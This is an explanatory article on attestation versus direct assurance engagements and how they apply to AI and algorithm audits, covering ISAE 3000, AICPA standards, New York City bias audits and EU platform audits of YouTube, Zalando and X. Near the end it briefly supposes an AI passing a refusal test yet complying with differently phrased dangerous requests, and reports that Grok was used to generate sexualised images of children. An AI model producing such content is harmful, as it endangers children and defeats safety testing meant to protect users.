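# Attestation and direct engagements in the design of AI audits

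## What is the difference between an attestation engagement and a direct engagement?

In an assurance engagement, an independent auditor gathers evidence and gives a conclusion meant to raise other people's confidence in a measurement or evaluation. The subject can be almost anything for which there is a benchmark, such as a company's carbon emissions, the security of its computers, or the decisions of an AI system that screens job applicants. Auditing standards divide these engagements into two types. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor, usually the company's management, measures the subject and the auditor checks the result. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the subject and reports the result.

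The definitions come from ISAE 3000 (Revised), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's general standard for assurance on anything except historical financial information. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022) reproduces the international text. The UK audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, publishes a UK edition with the same title and definitions (2020). UK auditors must follow that edition only for "public interest assurance engagements" that the regulator has specified. They may use it for other work unless the regulator has issued a more specific standard.

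### Who does what

An engagement under ISAE 3000 has five roles. The responsible party is responsible for the underlying subject matter, which is the thing under examination. The measurer or evaluator applies the criteria (the benchmarks) to the subject matter. The result is called the subject matter information, and it may be a number or a statement such as "this system complies with our policy". The engaging party hires the auditor. The auditor, whom the standards call the practitioner, gives the conclusion. The intended users are the people the auditor expects to use the report.

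One organisation can hold several roles. An employer that screens applicants with software is the responsible party, because it is responsible for the screening decisions. If it also calculates its own fairness statistics and hires the auditor, it is the measurer and the engaging party too. Regulators and applicants are the intended users. If the employer instead pays a consultant to calculate the statistics and a separate firm to check them, this is still an attestation engagement, because the measurer only has to be someone other than the auditor.

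Paragraph 12 of the standard distinguishes the two by who measures or evaluates the subject. In an attestation engagement, another party does this, and the auditor's conclusion addresses "whether the subject matter information is free from material misstatement". A misstatement is a difference between what somebody reported and what properly applying the criteria would give, including omissions and honest mistakes. In a direct engagement, the auditor applies the criteria, presents the result in the assurance report or alongside it, and gives a conclusion on that result.

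The level of assurance is a separate choice from the type of engagement. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and gives a more cautious conclusion about whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. Limited assurance should still noticeably raise users' confidence. Either type of engagement can provide either level of assurance, which gives four combinations.

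| | Attestation engagement | Direct engagement |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasonable assurance** | Another party measures. The auditor gives an opinion on the result. | The auditor measures, reports the result and gives an opinion on it. |
| **Limited assurance** | Another party measures. The auditor does less work and reports whether anything suggests a material misstatement. | The auditor measures with less work and gives a similarly guarded conclusion. |

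ISAE 3000 suits attestation engagements better than direct engagements. Its requirements are written for attestation engagements, and paragraph 2 allows auditors to use them for direct engagements "adapted and supplemented as necessary in the engagement circumstances". Some of them need substantial adaptation. For example, the standard defines the risk of material misstatement as the risk that the subject matter information is wrong before the engagement starts, but in a direct engagement there may be no such information until the auditor produces it. Two auditors could both cite ISAE 3000 for a direct engagement and have adapted this definition differently.

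### The same tool under each model

To illustrate the difference, suppose a hiring tool screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women and selects 400 of the men and 300 of the women. The criteria call for an impact ratio, which is the selection rate of the less-selected group divided by that of the more-selected group. This statistic also appears in New York City's bias audit law.

$$\frac{300/1000}{400/1000} = \frac{0.30}{0.40} = 0.75$$

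Suppose first that the employer calculates the ratio and hires an auditor to attest to it. The employer reports 0.82. It counted 28 women whom the tool had rejected but a recruiter later put back, which raises the women's rate to 32.8%. Under the criteria, only the tool's own selections count. The auditor traces the records, recalculates the ratio, and finds a misstatement of 0.07. The misstatement is material if it could change what users do with the figure, and here it plausibly could. If the employer corrects its report to 0.75, the auditor can give a clean conclusion. If the employer refuses, the auditor has to qualify the conclusion or go further and say that the reported figure is wrong.

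In a direct engagement, the employer hands over the records and calculates nothing. The auditor applies the formula, gets 0.75 and publishes it, so there is no company figure that could be wrong. But if the auditor makes the recruiter mistake, the report will show 0.82, and no second party is responsible for catching the error. This is one reason direct engagements draw objections about independence.

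If the employer instead calculates correctly and truthfully reports 0.75, the attesting auditor finds nothing wrong and issues a clean opinion, even though the tool selects women at three-quarters of the rate of men. The opinion is correct because it covers only whether the reported number matches the one that the criteria yield. A job applicant could easily misread "independently assured" as "fair".

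Switching to a direct engagement would not fix this. The auditor would report 0.75 and stop there, since the criteria contain a formula and no pass mark. A pass mark is what would change things. If the criteria also demanded a ratio of at least 0.80, an employer that claimed to meet them would be making a misstatement, and an auditor working directly would have to report that the tool fell short. (An employer that admitted falling short could still get a clean opinion on the admission.)

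### Two things that do not settle the type

In an attestation engagement, somebody else has already produced a result for the auditor to test. The auditor may still go beyond the company's paperwork to pull decision logs, run the tool on test cases and rebuild every statistic from raw data. Evidence, in ISAE 3000, is whatever information the auditor uses to reach the conclusion, and the auditor in the example could not have found the misstatement without redoing the sum. The accounting firm EY's *AICPA issues new guidance that is intended to expand the use* (2020) describes the American version of the distinction in the same way. In one kind of examination the accountant seeks assurance about a measurement that already exists, and in the other the accountant gets assurance by doing the measuring. So a line in an AI audit report such as "we ran our own tests" is weak evidence of a direct engagement.

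To tell which kind of engagement a report describes, a reader has to find out who first applied the criteria, because the wording of the opinion doesn't settle it. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can phrase an attestation conclusion in terms of the underlying subject matter, the subject matter information, or a statement by one of the parties. In the hiring example, the auditor could write that the tool's selections give an impact ratio of 0.75 under the formula, that the employer calculated its reported ratio properly, or that the employer's statement about the ratio is fair. The first of these wordings would also suit a direct engagement. Checking whose document contains the number doesn't settle it either, because an auditor in an attestation engagement sometimes presents the subject matter information in the assurance report.

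### How the American standards got a direct examination

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes its own standards for this work and uses "attestation" more broadly than ISAE 3000 does. The term covers the whole family of services, so in American usage a direct examination is also an attestation engagement. The AICPA's name for ISAE 3000's reasonable assurance attestation engagement is an assertion-based examination. The Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022) sets out three levels of service. An examination gives reasonable assurance and a review gives limited assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out a list of steps and reports the findings, with no opinion or assurance.

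Until 2020, a certified public accountant (CPA) could not perform an examination without an assertion, a statement by the responsible party that the subject meets the criteria or that the party has measured the subject against them. The MNCPA, Minnesota's society of CPAs, explained to its members that this requirement came from AT-C 205, the section then in force. The accounting firm CRI describes this as management "going first".

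A company that makes an assertion before the auditor begins needs a reasonable basis for it, and the auditor's later work can't replace the company's own process. The Journal of Accountancy article describes an imaginary day-care centre that wants a report on whether its policies meet the regulations. It has good policies and experienced managers, but no reasonable basis for an assertion, so it can have neither an assertion-based examination nor a review and chooses agreed-upon procedures instead. A small company with a purchased AI tool and no data staff might well be in the same position.

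The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board introduced direct examinations in September 2020 with Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements (SSAE) No. 21. The statement added section AT-C 206 for direct examinations and rewrote AT-C 205 to cover assertion-based ones. The Journal of Accountancy's *‘Direct examination’ engagement created by SSAE No. 21* (2020) reported that the responsible party in a direct examination need not measure anything or give a written assertion. It must still acknowledge responsibility for the underlying subject matter. Both kinds of examination give reasonable assurance. The change took effect for reports dated on or after June 15, 2022, and accountants could adopt it earlier.

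The board made the change because some companies lack the people or systems to measure a new and complicated subject. EY notes that before the change, many of these companies bought agreed-upon procedures or consulting, or went without a report. The board also wanted to bring American practice closer to the international standards, which already had direct engagements. EY gives the example of a royalty audit, in which the owner of a drug patent sends accountants to check what a licensee owes. The royalty rate may depend on whether the licensee sold to related companies at arm's length. Deciding that takes judgment, which the rules for agreed-upon procedures don't permit. In a direct examination, the accountant can make that judgment and give a single opinion.

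According to EY, the company rather than the auditor is responsible for the criteria in every examination, including whether they suit the purpose. When an employer hires a CPA to measure its hiring tool directly, the CPA does the calculation, but the employer still has a large say in what the CPA calculates.

ISAE 3000 also allows a direct engagement with limited assurance, but the AICPA appears to have no counterpart. SSAE No. 21 created only a direct examination. Reviews fall under AT-C 210, which the board revised a few months later to match the assertion-based section, according to the AICPA's *SSAE No. 22, Revisions to Attestation Review Standard for Clarity on Procedures* (2020). The day-care centre would have needed an assertion for a review as much as for an examination. The board's 2026 draft of AT-C 210 keeps this requirement. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026)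 quotes a paragraph under which the accountant should withdraw, where practicable, if a client that is also the responsible party refuses to give a written assertion. The absence of a direct review is an inference from these provisions, all of which support it.

### Can a CPA directly examine compliance with an AI law?

An auditor probably cannot use a direct engagement under AT-C 206 to examine whether a company complied. AT-C 206 excludes any subject for which another AT-C section requires an assertion-based engagement. *Wiley Practitioner's Guide to GAAS 2023*, a handbook for accountants, lists five such sections in its chapter *AT-C 206 Direct Examination Engagements*. Four of them concern financial forecasts, pro forma accounts, management's discussion of results, and controls at firms that process other companies' financial data. The fifth is AT-C 315, on compliance attestation. The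 guide's chapter *AT-C 315 Compliance Attestation* says the section covers compliance with the requirements of specified laws, regulations, rules, contracts or grants.

An AI statute is a specified law, so a CPA giving an opinion on whether a company complied with it must work under AT-C 205 and AT-C 315, which require the company to assess its own compliance first. A company that hasn't done so can still hire a CPA for agreed-upon procedures, which AT-C 315 also covers, and publish the findings without a conclusion. ISAE 3000's paragraph on direct engagements doesn't exclude opinions on compliance with specified laws, so an auditor working under the international standard may be able to give one without the company's own assessment.

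EY's summary is confusing on compliance. It lists "compliance with contractual terms or regulatory requirements" among the things that small companies could now have examined, but a few paragraphs later it excludes compliance attestation from the new standard. The royalty example has the same problem, because AT-C 315 also covers contracts. The exclusion deserves more weight because it matches the list in the practitioner's guide, and because the accountant in the day-care case tells her client that a direct examination is not available for compliance with regulations.

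A narrower request is harder to classify. Suppose a law defines the impact ratio, and an employer asks a CPA to calculate and report it, with no opinion on whether the employer obeyed the law. The subject is then the tool's selections, and the law supplies only the formula. The AICPA found such cases unclear enough to issue separate guidance, *Interpretation No. 1 of AT-C Section 315* (2022), on whether AT-C 315 governs an engagement when the measurement criteria come from a law, regulation, rule or contract. A CPA who wanted to use AT-C 206 for a ratio defined by statute would have to resolve that question first. The question would not arise for a formula from a voluntary industry standard, unless a law or contract made the standard binding.

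### The 2026 drafts

The Auditing Standards Board is revising these sections. A draft of February 26, 2026 rewrites AT-C 105 (the concepts common to all engagements), AT-C 205 and AT-C 210, and adds two sections on sustainability information. A companion draft of March 25 makes matching changes to other sections, including AT-C 206 and AT-C 315. Comments closed on June 30, and the AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026) lists 23 responses. The existing sections govern until the new text takes effect. It would apply to engagements beginning on or after June 15, 2029, assuming a final standard by the end of June 2027.

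Neither draft allows direct examinations of compliance. AICPA staff write in the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) that AT-C 206, the section on direct examinations, cannot be used for any subject that has its own section in the 300 series, as compliance does in AT-C 315.

The accounting firm RSM's comments on a draft AICPA standard show that the direct model is still unsettled. In its completed copy of the AICPA's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026), RSM objects to the draft's wording on who must make sure that the criteria in a direct examination are suitable. The draft makes the responsible party or the engaging party responsible for this, "as applicable", and RSM wants it to be the engaging party alone. The two are often the same company, but where a regulator or a customer hires the auditor, RSM's version would take the judgment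 away from the company under examination. RSM also asks that the responsible party confirm in writing that any uncorrected misstatements are immaterial. This is an odd request for an engagement in which the auditor produces the measurement, and it seems to be carried over from assertion-based work.

The sustainability sections matter for AI mainly as a precedent. Until now a CPA could in principle examine a company's sustainability performance directly, because the subject had no section of its own. If the board adopts the draft, an examination of sustainability information will require an assertion. AI systems have no section in the 300 series either, so a CPA can still examine them directly outside compliance work. A future AI section that followed the same pattern would require an assertion for those examinations too.

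## What are the strengths and weaknesses of each model?

### The case for attestation

Auditors carry out attestation engagements more often than direct ones. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) says this is because managers are responsible for the business, so they should be able to say how it measures up, and because they know better than an outsider who will read the information and what those readers want from it. Managers also see their own systems every day, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, stressed in its release for *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007). An auditor lacks that familiarity and has to use interviews, documents and observation to work out where errors could arise.

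Attestation also keeps the company accountable. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 101 Attest Engagements*, an auditor may gather information to help a company evaluate itself, but the company must accept responsibility for the resulting assertion. Before 2007, PCAOB rules for audits of financial controls went further and required the auditor to decline to give an opinion if management had not accepted responsibility for the controls.

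Without such rules, the auditor can end up doing the company's checking for it. The background notes to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004) say that some companies may have come to rely on their auditors as an extra "control" in the year-end rush. The board responded by treating any material misstatement that the auditor found first as a strong sign that the company's own controls were inadequate.

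ICAEW also argues that an assertion defines what the auditor is auditing. For example, a company that runs payroll for other businesses describes its system and controls, and states that the description is fair and the controls work. The auditor then reports on that statement. ICAEW thinks an auditor could hardly accept the job without the description, because the risk would be very high and readers could not identify which controls the opinion covered. An opinion that "the safeguards on this AI model work" would have the same problem if nobody had listed the safeguards.

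The drawback is that whoever writes the list can leave things off it. A developer with ten safeguards might describe only the seven that work. In the payroll case, management is responsible for the completeness of the description, so the auditor at least has a claim of completeness to test.

ICAEW also describes a direct engagement that works without any such list. UK firms that hold clients' money or investments must follow the Financial Conduct Authority's client assets rules (CASS), and auditors report directly on these firms. The regime is long established and prescriptive enough for an auditor to presume a common core of controls at every firm, though ICAEW concedes that one could call the subject unidentifiable here too. Managers also confirm to the auditor in writing that they are responsible for the records and systems and that, as far as they know, the firm has complied, apart from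 breaches they have already disclosed. This confirmation is close to an assertion, although it goes to the auditor.

### The case for direct engagements

A direct engagement can go ahead when the company has nothing to assert. That was the AICPA's main reason for creating one, and governments have used the model for much longer. The explanatory memorandum to the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *Proposed International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* (2011) notes that direct engagements had become common in the public sector over the preceding decades. Many of them are "value for money" audits of ministries that may never have measured their own efficiency, or may not want to publish the results. An AI company that a regulator suspects of breaking the rules might be just as reluctant, and a self-assessment it was forced to write would be of little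 use.

The direct model also stops management from framing the result, because the auditor looks at the raw records before anyone has said that the impact ratio is 0.82 or that a security hole is minor.

In some direct engagements the auditor also selects or develops the criteria, which is useful when a subject has no accepted benchmark. But this gives one firm a lot of control, because it designs the test, runs it and vouches for the result. The IAASB draft advised auditors in this position to take particular care that the criteria were suitable, to consider discussing the choice with the other parties, and to disclose the basis for it in the report.

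### Can an auditor be independent of its own measurement?

Direct engagements seem to have a built-in self-review threat, the accounting term for the risk that arises when auditors judge work that they or their firm produced. People tend to go easy on their own work and miss their own mistakes. ICAEW finds it hard to see how an auditor can calculate figures and then give a conclusion on them without breaking the independence rules. It reports that many auditors are cautious about such work unless a law or regulation requires a direct report.

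The IAASB replied in its 2011 memorandum that the auditor in a direct engagement is independent of the company, the subject, the client and the readers. It conceded that the auditor cannot be independent of the reported result, having produced it. The board considered the engagement valuable because an outsider does the measuring and collects evidence similar in quantity and quality to that in an attestation engagement.

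The reply works well for bias, because an outside auditor has less reason than the employer to want a flattering impact ratio, and any pressure from the fee exists under both models. It works less well for plain error, such as the recruiter mistake, because independence from the employer does not help reveal it.

Members of the IAASB saw this difficulty while drafting. In an attestation engagement, the company's misstatement is separate from the auditor's failure to detect it, but the board acknowledged that the two can't be separated in a direct engagement. It still kept the same definition of misstatement for both models, reasoning that readers get a wrong figure either way.

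The usual way to catch errors is to have someone else check the work. A separate team or another firm could repeat the calculation, or the auditor could publish enough data and detail about its method for outsiders to do so. Each option restores some of the separation between calculating and checking that attestation has from the start, at some extra cost.

### Sarbanes-Oxley section 404

The closest natural comparison between the models comes from American financial reporting. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404(a) requires the managers of a public company to assess its internal control over financial reporting each year and publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to attest to that assessment.

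Companies and auditors disagreed from the start about what attesting meant. The PCAOB received 189 comment letters on its first draft standard, and some companies argued that the auditor should evaluate only management's process and the tests run by management and internal auditors, because more would duplicate work. Investors and auditors wanted the auditor to test the controls. The PCAOB sided with them, reasoning that an auditor who looked only at what management had done could not be confident enough that management was right. Readers who saw an auditor's name beside a statement that controls were effective would also assume that the auditor had tested them.

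*Auditing Standard No. 2* therefore required two opinions in every report. One covered management's assessment and the other covered the controls themselves. The earlier draft had normally asked only for an opinion on the assessment, and the board had spotted a problem with that when the news was bad. If managers admit that their controls are ineffective and the auditor writes that this assessment "is fairly stated", a hurried reader may think all is well. (The clean opinion on an honestly reported ratio of 0.75 carries the same danger.)

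By 2007 the PCAOB had concluded that the audits brought significant benefits and cost more than expected. Board member Daniel Goelzer, in the PCAOB's *Statement on Adoption of Auditing Standard No. 5 and Related Proposals*, credited the audits and management's assessments together with thousands of corrected deficiencies. The new standard kept the opinion on the controls and dropped the opinion on management's assessment. The PCAOB gave these reasons:

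- The dropped opinion was redundant, because the opinion on the controls gave the same information more clearly.
- It confused people about the scope of the work. It covered whether management's statement was right, and many could take it for a verdict on how management had reached that statement.

The board also removed a related requirement for auditors to evaluate management's assessment process. Companies had begun to treat the auditors' rulebook as guidance for their own assessments. Compliance Week reported that Zoe-Vonna Palmrose, a deputy chief accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said the change answered concerns that outside auditors were driving management's evaluation.

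The SEC, which had to approve the standard, added in *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Approving Proposed Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) that an opinion on management's process could raise audit costs without a matching benefit. A few commenters, including ICAEW, told the SEC that it was keeping the wrong opinion and that the direct opinion meant unnecessary work. The argument has never fully ended, and Cunningham (2025) told a House subcommittee that a reassessment of section 404(b) was overdue.

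### Is the section 404 audit a direct engagement?

ICAEW gives the section 404 audit as its example of a direct engagement and quotes the auditor's opinion that "the company maintained, in all material respects, effective internal control". The wording is direct, but under ISAE 3000 the wording does not determine whether an engagement is direct or attestation.

Managers of US public companies still have to assess their controls and publish the result. ISAE 3000 classifies engagements by who does the measuring, so the audit of those controls is better classed as an attestation engagement with a directly worded opinion. It also doesn't fit ICAEW's own definition of a direct engagement, in which the responsible party does not present the information in a report. The PCAOB still describes the work as an audit of management's assessment, and calls *Auditing Standard No. 5* the standard on attestation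 engagements that section 404(b) refers to.

ICAEW's label probably reflects older vocabulary. Until ISAE 3000 was revised, the international term was "direct reporting" engagement, which emphasizes what the auditor reports on. ICAEW's view also has some merit in substance, since the auditor now tests the controls without having to evaluate management's process and could reach the same opinion if management's report did not exist.

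In 2007, the PCAOB rejected having auditors report on management's claims about internal controls. It kept the arrangement in which the company assesses its own controls while the auditor tests them directly and gives an opinion on them. Because companies continued to assess their own controls, the change did not replace attestation with a direct engagement. Classifying the change correctly affects what the history can prove about the two models.

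### Does management's answer sway the auditor?

Framing can matter because auditors may be unable to ignore what management tells them. *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments* (Earley, Hoffman and Joe, 2008) reports an experiment, set under *Auditing Standard No. 2*, on how knowing management's severity rating for a control problem affected auditors' own initial assessments. The rating influenced the auditors, and the design allowed the researchers to conclude that the influence was unintentional. They attributed it to the "curse of knowledge", the inability to set aside information one already has.

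Earley and colleagues reduced management's influence by asking auditors to assess in writing how likely the problem was to affect the financial statements and how large the effect could be. The experiment concerned initial assessments, so it does not show that the bias lasts through weeks of testing and review and affects the final opinion.

Pressure can have a similar effect. Most US public companies announce their annual earnings before the auditor has finished. *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion* describes an experiment by Bhaskar, Hopkins and Schroeder in which an early announcement made audit partners and senior managers less likely to recommend adjustments. The researchers explain that the announcement pushes auditors towards management's goals. An AI company would put its auditor in much the same position if it published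 its safety results at a product launch and brought in the auditor afterwards.

A hypothetical example shows when this influence should decide the choice between the two models. Suppose a company gets its impact ratio wrong 10% of the time, and so does an auditor who starts from the raw records. In a direct engagement, the published figure is then wrong 10% of the time. In an attestation engagement where the auditor recalculates everything and isn't influenced by the company's figure, the published figure is wrong only if both make the same error, which happens at most 1% of the time. (This assumes that they reach the right answer whenever they disagree.) If the auditor instead accepts half of the company's wrong figures, the error rate is 5%, which is still lower than in a direct engagement. But a company with a motive to flatter itself might be wrong 30% of the time. If the auditor still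 accepts half of its wrong figures, the error rate is 15%, which is higher than in a direct engagement.

Direct reporting does not remove every bias. *The Unintended Consequences of Material Weakness Reporting on Auditors' Acceptance of Aggressive Client Reporting* (Bauer, Bucaro and Estep, 2020) describes an experiment in which auditors who had reported a material weakness in a client's controls then accepted more aggressive accounting from that client than auditors who had reported none. A material weakness is a flaw that could plausibly let a material misstatement through. The researchers attribute the effect to licensing, in which people who have just done the right thing feel freer to relax their standards.

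Testing the controls also doesn't guarantee that the auditor finds their weaknesses. The results in *Material Weakness Discovery Lag and Misstatement Risk in a Constrained Control Testing Environment* (Calvin, 2017) are consistent with auditors missing most material weaknesses in the first year they exist, possibly while following the standards. Earlier research found that companies and their auditors often fail to report existing weaknesses, and *Exploring the Auditor's Role in Internal Control Misreporting* (Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka) uses the PCAOB's confidential data to study the auditor's part in this.

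None of these studies compares an attestation engagement with a direct engagement on the same subject, and such research seems very scarce. The 2007 change does not provide that comparison either, because auditors tested the controls both before and after it, and because the PCAOB changed much else at the same time, including how auditors chose which controls to test and how far they could use other people's work.

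### What carries over to AI

The findings about judgment probably carry over to AI audits, because they concern people more than financial accounts. An auditor who reads that a developer rates a flaw in a chatbot's safety filter as "low severity" is likely to shift their own rating towards it. The remedy, which should also carry over, is for the auditor to write down how likely misuse is and how much harm it could do, preferably before seeing the developer's rating.

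ICAEW's point about identifying the subject matters more for AI than for client money. No rules for AI developers are both as old and as prescriptive as CASS, so an auditor can't assume that developers share a core set of safeguards and needs someone to describe what each developer has in place.

The accounting evidence is little help in judging whether an AI test measures the right thing. US companies can assess their controls against an established framework, and the studies above examine whether auditors judge those controls correctly. AT Section 101 does require criteria to be relevant to the subject and precise enough for competent people to get materially similar results, but relevance is harder to check than similarity of results. Suppose a developer reports that its AI refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests, and an auditor repeats the test and also gets 98. The figure is correct under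 either model of engagement, but the AI may still comply with a dangerous request phrased in a way the test did not cover.

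## Which model do audits under existing algorithm laws follow?

Laws that require algorithm audits seldom use the terms "attestation" and "direct engagement", and few auditors working under them say which model they followed. Readers usually have to infer the model from who applied the criteria first, so most classifications of these audits are interpretations.

### The criterion audit

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, a team of auditors (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes two approaches that it bases loosely on direct and attestation engagements. In "direct assessment", the auditor gets access to the AI model and tests it. In "indirect verification", the company tests its own system and submits the evidence, and the auditor judges the quality of that work.

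The team's own proposal, the "criterion audit", uses indirect verification. An outside auditor decides whether a system meets a public list of criteria drawn from a law or standard. The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor learns how the system works through a questionnaire or interviews, and asks whether anyone has tested it for bias.
2. The company submits documents for each criterion. The auditor forms a first opinion and can ask for more documents or interviews.
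3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for instance by reading official communication logs or watching the company repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion.
5. The system receives a certificate that records whether it passed or failed.

Lam and colleagues give two reasons for preferring indirect verification. It is efficient, because companies with internal audit teams already produce much of the evidence, and some companies run hundreds of algorithms. It also keeps auditors at a critical distance, since those who run the tests may be poor judges of their own rigour, a worry ICAEW shares about direct engagements. They concede that direct assessment may be the better safeguard against rubber-stamping. They all work for BABL AI, which has sold these audits since 2022, and they disclose that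 wide adoption of AI audits is in their business interest.

Indirect verification relies on the company's documents more than attestation has to. In the third step above, the company may redo the calculation while the auditor watches, whereas an attesting auditor could rebuild the figures independently. Watching the recalculation would expose an invented figure, but if the records are wrong, the second calculation will be wrong too. The framework lets the method vary with the importance of the evidence, so a cautious auditor could do more.

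The criterion audit also fits the attestation model only in part. The company measures its system's bias and the auditor checks the measurement, as in an attestation engagement. But the company doesn't have to state that it meets the criteria. It hands over documents, and the auditor is the first to decide whether each criterion is satisfied, which is closer to a direct engagement.

### New York City's Local Law 144

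Lam and colleagues wrote criteria for New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which requires bias audits of automated tools used in hiring and promotion. The city's final rule took effect in July 2023. It defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", which must at least assess the tool's disparate impact by race or ethnicity and by sex. The natural reading is that the auditor measures this impact, as in a direct engagement.

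Under Lam and colleagues' criteria, the audited company does the analysis and the auditor decides whether it was done in good faith and to an adequate standard. Eight of the 14 criteria concern the analysis, three require someone at the company to be accountable for bias risks, and three require a risk assessment. The law requires neither the accountability nor the risk assessment, but Lam and colleagues argue that an auditor can't vouch for the rigour of the numbers without knowing how the company produced them.

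The criteria cover the choices behind an impact ratio as well as the arithmetic. For example, the company must justify what it counts as a positive outcome, such as an interview or a job offer. An auditor who asked the employer in the earlier example about this would probably have learned that it was counting women whom a recruiter had put back. The risk assessment can expose subtler problems. If a tool shows candidates in pages and recruiters mostly contact those on the first page, a ratio based on who appears anywhere in the list might not reveal bias in the ranking.

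Both approaches seem compatible with the city's independence rules. The rules exclude auditors who helped use, develop or distribute the tool, or who have a financial interest in a company that does. An auditor can calculate impact ratios without any such involvement or interest.

The choice of model matters less here than it would under a stricter law, because an employer complies however bad the ratios are, as long as it has an audit from the past year and publishes a summary of the results. Lam and colleagues add that little stops companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Such an auditor can do more harm under indirect verification, where the easy course is to accept weak documents, than in a direct assessment, where the auditor still has to calculate the ratios.

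### What the EU requires of platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission and pay for an independent audit every year. Its duties extend to the algorithms that recommend posts, target advertisements and moderate content, although it isn't an AI law. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for the audits, and its preamble mentions chat functions built on large language models.

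Auditors must reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance on every obligation, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. They must test the platform's internal controls for each obligation and analyse whether the platform complied. They must test the algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary. According to the preamble, methods for auditing algorithmic systems should include tests, such as reproducing the platform's accuracy figures or attacking a system to see whether it fails.

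Before the audit starts, the platform must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on that information. If the platform meets its own benchmarks but the auditor has reservations about them, the auditor gives a "positive with comments" opinion. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) quotes Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation as saying that platforms could in effect supply the "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework". The auditor chooses the tests, and the platform may not influence that choice, but even good tests can't make up for a weak benchmark.

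The regulation prescribes neither model. It defines a misstatement as an omission or error in what the platform tells or shows the auditor, which suits attestation. But Article 5's list of what the platform must provide before the audit does not include a statement that it has complied. An auditor could therefore accept the benchmarks and be the first to decide whether the platform met them, which would be a direct engagement.

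The act requires platforms to assess the risks that their services pose to society, and auditors must judge whether they did so diligently. This resembles attestation because the platform reports first. However, the platform's report is about those risks, so the auditor can be the first to evaluate whether the platform met its duty to assess them, even when the report runs to hundreds of pages.

### Audits of YouTube and Zalando

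The large accounting firms have chosen attestation. EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) opens with a report in which Google's Irish subsidiary asserts that YouTube complied, apart from listed exceptions. Management accepts responsibility for interpreting the law, developing the benchmarks and having a reasonable basis for the assertion. EY examines the assertion under the AICPA standards and ISAE 3000. EY's American firm signed the audit report, and American accountants need an assertion from the company before they can give an opinion on compliance with a law.

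EY worded its opinion directly, stating that apart from the exceptions, "YouTube complied with the applicable Specified Requirements". Section 404 audits also combine a self-assessment with a directly worded opinion.

EY examined YouTube's algorithms only as far as it needed to for evidence of compliance. Its opinion gives no assurance "on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", so it does not establish whether YouTube's recommendations are safe for teenagers. EY also warns that a different but acceptable benchmark could produce a materially different measurement.

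Deloitte's August 2025 report on the online fashion retailer Zalando also came from an attestation engagement. Deloitte evaluated management's statement of compliance under ISAE 3000. It could not rely on Zalando's internal controls to work as intended, so it tested the underlying records and processes. Zalando complied with 71 requirements and partly failed four, which concerned its transparency reports and its handling of notices about illegal content. Deloitte gave no conclusion on another 19 because the situations they cover had not arisen.

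Deloitte's disclaimer on algorithms is narrower than EY's. Deloitte gives no assurance on algorithms "except on those aspects" that matter for compliance with the act. Both firms used the attestation model, so the difference can't be due to the choice of model.

In the Zalando audit, it is unclear what management based its statement on if the auditor couldn't rely on the controls. Deloitte sometimes had a similar difficulty because it couldn't find a second set of data to check that Zalando's records were complete.

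### Two audits of X

The social network X appears to have had audits of both types. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers August 2024 to June 2025 and follows ISAE 3000. X's managers accept responsibility for evaluating X against the requirements and for "its statement of compliance", so the audit is best read as an attestation engagement, though the management statement printed in the report contains no claim that X complied.

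BDO gave a positive conclusion on 51 of the 75 requirements, some with comments. For another 14, no event had triggered X's processes, so BDO checked only how those processes were designed. BDO gave no opinion on the remaining 10 because the Commission was investigating X over them, and BDO could not obtain enough documentation about the reasons for the investigations or the criteria behind them.

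Other auditors also withheld verdicts because of investigations. Zornetta's count for the first year of audits is 14 such requirements for Facebook, 14 for Instagram and 19 for AliExpress. The public most needs an independent view on the points under investigation, and neither model requires an auditor to wait for the regulator.

The Commission has since ruled on matters that correspond by subject to five of BDO's ten requirements (25.1, 39.1 to 39.3, and 40.12). On December 5, 2025, it fined X €120 million. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes this as the first non-compliance decision under the act. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users and that its public archive of advertisements was not transparent or reliable enough. The decision also covered researchers' access to public data, according to the European Audiovisual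 Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* reported in July 2026 that the EU had accepted X's proposed remedies.

The Commission does not appear to have ruled on the other five, which concern notices about illegal content (16.5 and 16.6) and the assessment and reduction of risks to society (34.1, 34.2 and 35.1). Grok, the AI chatbot built into X, has made the risk duties more pressing. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users generated at least 23,000 sexualised images of children with it in late 2025 and early 2026. None of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. The Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026.

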